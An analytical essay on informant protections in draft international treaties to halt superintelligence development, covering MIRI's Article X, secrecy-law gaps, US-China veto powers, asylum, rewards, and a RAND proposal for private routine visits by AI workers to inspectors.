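In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a draft AI treaty with the protections for informants that the nuclear and chemical treaties lack. Article X forbids governments to punish people who report violations and requires governments to offer them asylum. But it does not mention secrecy laws, and the United States and China could each probably block a finding that they had mistreated an informant.

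The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. Governments would mainly limit training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. They would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

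Inspectors can count the chips in a building they know about, but they may need an informant to find one that a government has hidden. Scher and colleagues point out that states may be unable to see inside a rival's military facilities. They also think some people in a secret program may fear superintelligence themselves and want to report the program.

Research is even easier to hide than a data center. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites Barnett's finding that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two recent models. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on such research and informally ranks informants first among the measures against covert projects.

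### What Article X offers an informant

Article X covers anyone who, in good faith, gives the treaty's members or its technical body credible information about a violation, including an attempted or planned one. Concealed chips, undeclared data centers and false declarations all count. So does any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, even if it breaks no rule. Employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers can qualify, as can relatives and close associates who help the informant or are in danger because of the report.

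Members must prevent reprisals, including dismissal, blacklisting, threats, violence, visa cancellation, criminal action, imprisonment and restriction of movement. The technical body must run a secure channel that accepts anonymous reports, and each member must set up a domestic channel that connects to it. Nobody may reveal an informant's identity unless strictly necessary, and then only with measures to protect the person. Breaking the ban on reprisals or the rule on identities is itself a violation of the treaty.

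Members must also offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their journey. Such a document could have helped Edward Snowden in Moscow after the State Department cancelled his passport.

Article X protects a report to any member, so an American who told the Chinese government about a secret American data center would have the same protection as one who told the technical body. German law would treat the equivalent report as a crime with the same penalty as treason. But Article X does not cover reports to newspapers, so an informant who went to the press because the technical body had ignored her would have to rely on her own country's law.

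Article X also sets no limit on how much an informant may hand over. She could give a rival's intelligence service the full design of a model, and her government would have to accept this if she did it in good faith to prove a violation. Few governments would agree to that. A clause that covered only facts governments already had to declare, such as the number of chips in a data center, would be easier to accept.

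Another weakness of Article X is that it gives nobody the job of deciding whether information is "credible". An engineer who sees only one part of a program may honestly mistake a permitted training run for a banned one. The European Court of Human Rights would protect her if she had checked carefully, but under Article X her own government could argue that a mistaken report was never credible.

### Two other drafts

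If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, has its own version of Article X. The informant clauses are almost identical, but in the website's version a majority of the treaty's governing council can approve an inspection, whereas Scher and colleagues require every member to agree. This difference matters only if the council has at least three members, because a majority of two is both members.

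An earlier draft treaty, from 2023, would also cap training at 10^24 operations, but its clause on informants is much weaker. Members would commit to establishing "appropriate protections" for people who report unlawful or dangerous AI development. The draft does not define these protections or mention asylum, and it leaves the creation of an international agency to later negotiations. It would require civilian AI developers to report suspected violations, but not the staff of military laboratories, where a government would be more likely to hide a violation.

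| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | The 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected recipients | The technical body or any member | The treaty's agency or any member | The state where the work takes place, or a trusted international agency |
| Ban on reprisals | Detailed, and includes criminal action | Almost identical | "Appropriate protections", not defined |
| Asylum and travel papers | Yes, including family | Yes, including family | None |
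| Approval of an inspection | Every council member | A majority of the council | Left to later negotiation |
| Duty to pass all information to the United States and China | Yes | None in its Article X | None |

### Would Article X stop a prosecution?

Article X voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report, including terms in non-disclosure agreements. This would help an employee of a private AI company, who mainly risks a lawsuit, but it would do little for an engineer in a state laboratory. Although she has probably signed a secrecy agreement too, secrecy statutes would apply to her even if she hadn't.

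The informant would have to rely on the ban on reprisals, which covers criminal action and imprisonment. Her government could reply that it was not retaliating, because it prosecutes everyone who discloses secrets, whatever their reason. British judges accepted a similar argument when Julian Assange claimed that the United States was pursuing him for his political opinions.

Scher and colleagues could have avoided this dispute by adding one sentence that makes the duty to report violations override secrecy laws, as the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention does. Article IX of their draft requires each member to enact or amend laws so that it can punish people who do forbidden research, but Article X does not require members to amend the secrecy laws that would put an informant in prison.

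The gap matters in the United States because courts will not enforce some treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A presidential order may be a quicker partial solution. Scher suggests that leaders publicly encourage people to report covert research and declare that taking part in it is a serious offence, even under orders. He cites James Schlesinger, the CIA director who in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An American president controls access to most classified information and so could issue a similar order authorizing employees to give certain facts to the technical body. Disclosures within those limits would be lawful, although a later president could withdraw the order.

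### What Washington and Beijing could block or learn

The treaty's executive council would start with two members, the United States and China. If the council decided that a country had punished an informant, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI chips or call for sanctions. Losing chips would be a serious penalty for a government that had cheated to train a larger model.

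However, all "proactive" council decisions require consensus. If China imprisoned an engineer for reporting a data center, the council apparently could not rule against China without China's own vote. The American government would have the same veto. A lawyer could argue that ruling on a complaint is reactive, not proactive, but the draft provides no other voting rule for such a case. Only member governments can raise a complaint, so the informant could not bring one herself.

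The consensus rule works better against countries other than the United States and China. If France or India punished an informant, Washington and Beijing might well agree to act. Informants in the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI programs, would therefore have the weakest protection.

The United States or China could also block inspectors from checking an informant's claim about its own territory. A country has to open a site within 24 hours once the council orders an inspection, but the order needs the votes of both the United States and China.

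A report could still have consequences, because Article XII lets any member act on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Members must normally try measures such as sanctions first, but as a last resort they may sabotage or bomb the data center, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Relying on an informant such as Curveball, whose invented story about Iraqi weapons helped justify a war, would therefore be very dangerous. An automatic inspection would give governments a chance to discover a false report before anyone acted on it.

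The draft is also inconsistent about secrecy. Paragraph 2 of Article X requires the technical body to protect informants' identities, but paragraph 4 requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering or withholding any of it. A careful official might decide that the specific rule on identities takes priority, or that an informant's name is not information about compliance. The draft supports protecting identities in this way but does not settle the question.

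Even without a name, the content of a report can identify its source. If only 12 people knew that a training run had started on a particular night, a report that mentioned it would narrow the suspects to those 12. The technical body could reduce this risk by telling the two governments only which site was under suspicion, but the ban on filtering seems to rule this out. Reporting anonymously would prevent the body from passing on the informant's name, but she would have to identify herself later to claim asylum.

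Scher and colleagues had a good reason to give both powers all the information. Neither is likely to trust an international body to judge the other's compliance, and each wants to check the evidence itself. An exception for anything that could identify an informant would preserve most of that arrangement.

### Asylum and money

Article X obliges members to offer asylum but does not specify which member must take a particular informant. Each could wait for another to volunteer, as the governments that turned away Mordechai Vanunu and Edward Snowden did. The article also does not mention extradition, so a host might admit an informant and later face a request to send her back on a charge of theft.

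Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the 1951 Refugee Convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement, because it does not clearly cover people who fear punishment for reporting AI violations. A supplementary agreement would probably be easier, since members could agree to admit informants without changing the definition of a refugee for everyone else.

In a footnote, they also suggest that members might explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity, which could make asylum harder to get. Someone who has probably committed such a crime cannot be a refugee under the Convention. An engineer who worked on a banned model for a year before reporting it might therefore lose her claim, although she would know far more than a colleague who had only heard rumours. Members could still give her humanitarian protection, but they would need to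 add an exception to the exclusion for people who report their own projects.

Article X offers no payment. Scher and colleagues note that compensation could encourage more reports but "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Scher is more favourable to rewards in his later paper, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. It offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects through their reports and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

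That model would be hard to copy. The commission can pay informants a share of the fines it collects, but the draft treaty imposes no fines on governments. The council's members fund the regular budget, so if rewards came from it, China would help pay a Chinese engineer for exposing China. In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest paying only after someone has independently confirmed the claim. This would discourage invented reports. But under the consensus rule, a government could prevent that confirmation, and therefore the reward, by keeping inspectors away.

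A modest income and help finding work would raise fewer problems than a large reward. An engineer who leaves her country loses her salary and perhaps her pension, and replacing them would not make her rich.

### Routine visits to a protected building

An informant first has to get a message out. Software that hides internet traffic is of little use to an employee whose government has installed a camera above her desk or secretly taken control of her computer. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organization RAND, propose a way for her to speak in person without drawing attention to herself.

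Under this scheme, a country that joined the treaty would regularly send many of its AI workers to a building secured by the inspectors, perhaps an office near their workplace. Each worker would speak to the inspectors in private, and every visit would last the same time so that guards outside could not tell from its length who had made a report. If 300 employees visited in a month, the visits alone would leave the government with 300 suspects. Large AI projects have enough staff for this. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini.

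An employee may notice that her government has made a false declaration even if she does not know that it has broken the treaty. During the visit, she could read the declarations that concern her own work on a computer supplied by her government. A government representative and an inspector would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. The inspector could check a digital fingerprint of the files to confirm that they matched the declarations the inspectors had received. If a declaration listed 1,000 chips in a hall where she had installed 3,000, she could tell the inspectors later in private.

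The two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a suspected violation in general terms and give enough information for an investigation, but they could not bring out models, data or code. Inspectors would have to keep to an agreed set of questions, and an employee could report any inspector who pressed her for trade secrets to her government.

These limits are an improvement on Article X. If a government has agreed that its employees may give inspectors certain facts, an employee who gives only those facts is making an authorized disclosure and doesn't need a court to excuse a crime. The government would still have to write the permission into its secrecy rules, but could do so without opening all its secrets to anyone who acted in good faith. The visits would also be more private than the interviews with researchers in the Machine Intelligence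 Research Institute's draft, because the researcher's home government may oversee those interviews.

Baker and colleagues have several doubts about their own scheme. A government might leave important people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with published papers and social media, or ask visitors questions that only someone in the job could answer. Inspectors also can't see everyone, because the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud computing business have around 100,000 employees each. The visits would have to focus on the most relevant staff.

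Baker and colleagues' main doubt is whether protection, money and asylum would persuade anyone to talk when a government is determined to divide up the work and keep its staff loyal. AI may make the problem worse, because a project that needs fewer human engineers has fewer potential informants. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might have to train AI systems to report violations themselves, but admit that humans could remove this behaviour.

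The visits would work best for violations at declared sites. The staff of a secret military data center would not be on any list. But its government would need people to supply chips, connect electricity and maintain cooling equipment, and some of them might also work at declared sites and attend the visits.

The scheme would also give foreign officials regular private access to a country's AI engineers, which intelligence services would see as an opportunity to recruit them. Having inspectors from several countries present would reduce this risk, since they could watch one another.

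### Could governments set this up within a year?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rated whistleblower programs "High" for feasibility and estimated that governments could design and implement them in less than a year. The programs they describe include asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

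The rating is mostly about technology. "High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle, which is reasonable for a program that mainly needs laws, offices and trained staff. They also assume that governments feel as much urgency as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

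Governments can act fast in an emergency, but a frightened government might make its AI secrecy stricter instead of protecting informants. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 2001 attacks, but that law expanded the government's surveillance powers. An informant program would require a government to give up some of its power to punish leaks.

The American visa program for Soviet weapons scientists is a less encouraging precedent. After Congress reopened it, officials took more than two and a half years to put the new rules into effect, even though the program exposed no American secrets. Governments could probably open a reporting office within a year, but amending secrecy laws in every member country and agreeing on who would take the informants would almost certainly take longer.

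### What existing AI law covers

Scher and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as a precedent. Recital 172, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the Union's general protections for whistleblowers to people who report violations of the Act. For example, an employee could rely on those protections after reporting that a company failed to notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that models above that level pose a systemic risk.

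She could not rely on them if the company had trained the model solely for a defence ministry. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, so she would have no violation of the Act to report. The Act would normally still cover a model that the company also sold to the public. Even then, the general protections come from a 2019 directive that preserves national rules on classified information, so an employee who proved her claim with a classified document could still face prosecution. The AI Act is therefore a poor precedent for state programs, though a useful one for commercial AI.

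The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. The treaty is binding, but it does not cover national defence, and members do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

No government has adopted Article X. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, then adding the stricter rules in stages. Routine visits by employees could fit an early stage, because two governments could test them at a few declared data centers before agreeing on any limit to training.

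### An engineer finds an undeclared data center

Suppose the United States and China have both joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty as drafted, without changing their secrecy laws. An engineer maintains the cooling system in an undeclared data center with 2,000 H100 chips. The control room display shows that the chips have spent a month on one training run.

At 40 percent of their rated speed, 2,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10^17 operations a second and pass the limit of 10^24 operations in roughly 15 days. After a month, they have performed about twice the permitted number. Sixteen H100s, the largest group allowed outside a monitored building, would take about five years to reach the limit, also at 40 percent of their rated speed.

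The engineer can report the violation by giving the address of the building, the number of chips and the date the run began. She does not have to understand the model or copy any code. Inspectors could visit the building to check the address and count the chips, and could compare the date with electricity records.

#### If she is American

The engineer works for a military contractor and holds a security clearance. Her safest first step is to tell an inspector general who is entitled to receive the information. This is lawful, and because the United States is a member of the treaty, Article X also protects reports to American officials. She could also use the domestic channel that Article X requires, but American law would have to authorize the channel's staff to receive secrets.

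She may not trust either route if the president ordered the training run. She could send the facts to the technical body, but would risk up to ten years in prison for each count under the Espionage Act. A prosecutor might also use the section on disclosures to foreigners, which allows a life sentence or, in limited cases, the death penalty. Her lawyer would argue that Article X forbids the prosecution. In American law, a treaty that courts can directly apply overrides an older conflicting statute, so this defence could succeed. But Article X requires governments to "prohibit and prevent" retaliation, and a judge might read that as an instruction to Congress to pass a law. The judge might also agree with the prosecutor that enforcing a general secrecy law is not retaliation.

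The technical body must send the informant's report to both Washington and Beijing. China can demand an explanation, which the United States must provide within five days of acknowledging the demand. China can also ask for an inspection, but the United States can vote against it. The FBI could start looking for the informant before any inspector had seen the building.

The engineer would do better to leave the country first. People with security clearances usually have to report foreign travel in advance, but an ordinary holiday would not look suspicious. But Article X protects people who "provide" information, so no country has to promise her anything until she has provided some. She could send an anonymous report, fly to Canada the same day and then identify herself.

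As a member of the treaty, Canada would have to offer an American informant some protection, but it also has an extradition treaty with the United States and depends heavily on good relations with it. China would probably be happier to take her, but if she moved there, many Americans would see her as a defector and might dismiss her report as Chinese propaganda.

#### If she is Chinese

The engineer works at a state laboratory, and officials have classified the data center. China also has to set up a domestic channel, but her report would go to the same state she is accusing. If the leadership ordered the training run, officials might soon identify her even if she sent an anonymous message from a monitored network.

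If she told the technical body, and officials certified the facts as top secret, she could face at least ten years in prison or, in the most serious cases, the death penalty. China's constitution does not establish that treaties override the criminal law, and a court would be unlikely to settle that question itself in a closed trial. China would need to amend its secrecy and criminal laws before she could safely rely on Article X.

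She would also find it hard to contact the technical body. Under the treaty, American inspectors would be at declared Chinese data centers to approve larger training runs, but not at hers. If she got a message out, the technical body would have to pass it to Beijing. Chinese officials could then refuse an inspection and question everyone who knew how many chips the building held.

The United States would take her report seriously and could check it with satellites and its own intelligence sources. That might help expose the data center, but it would not get the engineer out of China, because she needs approval for every trip abroad. Article X forbids members to restrict an informant's movement as a reprisal, but the approval requirement predates her report. A Chinese border officer would not accept an American safe-conduct document.

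She could try to reach an American diplomatic mission. In 2012 the activist Chen Guangcheng took refuge in the US embassy in Beijing, and after negotiations China let him fly to New York with his wife and children. An engineer with military secrets would have more in common with Wang Lijun, a senior police official who had fled to the American consulate in Chengdu earlier that year. He left after about a day and went into Chinese custody, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years for defection and other crimes.

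If she escaped with her family, she would have a better chance of asylum than the American engineer. The United States would want her information, the CIA could arrange her admission, and her fear of an unfair trial would be easy to prove. The American could leave much more easily but might struggle to find a friendly country willing to keep her.

The routine visits would help the Chinese engineer most, because she could report the data center without secretly contacting foreigners or asking to travel. Beijing would have no reason to put the staff of a hidden site on the list, but she might already be scheduled to meet the inspectors if she also maintained the cooling system at a declared data center.
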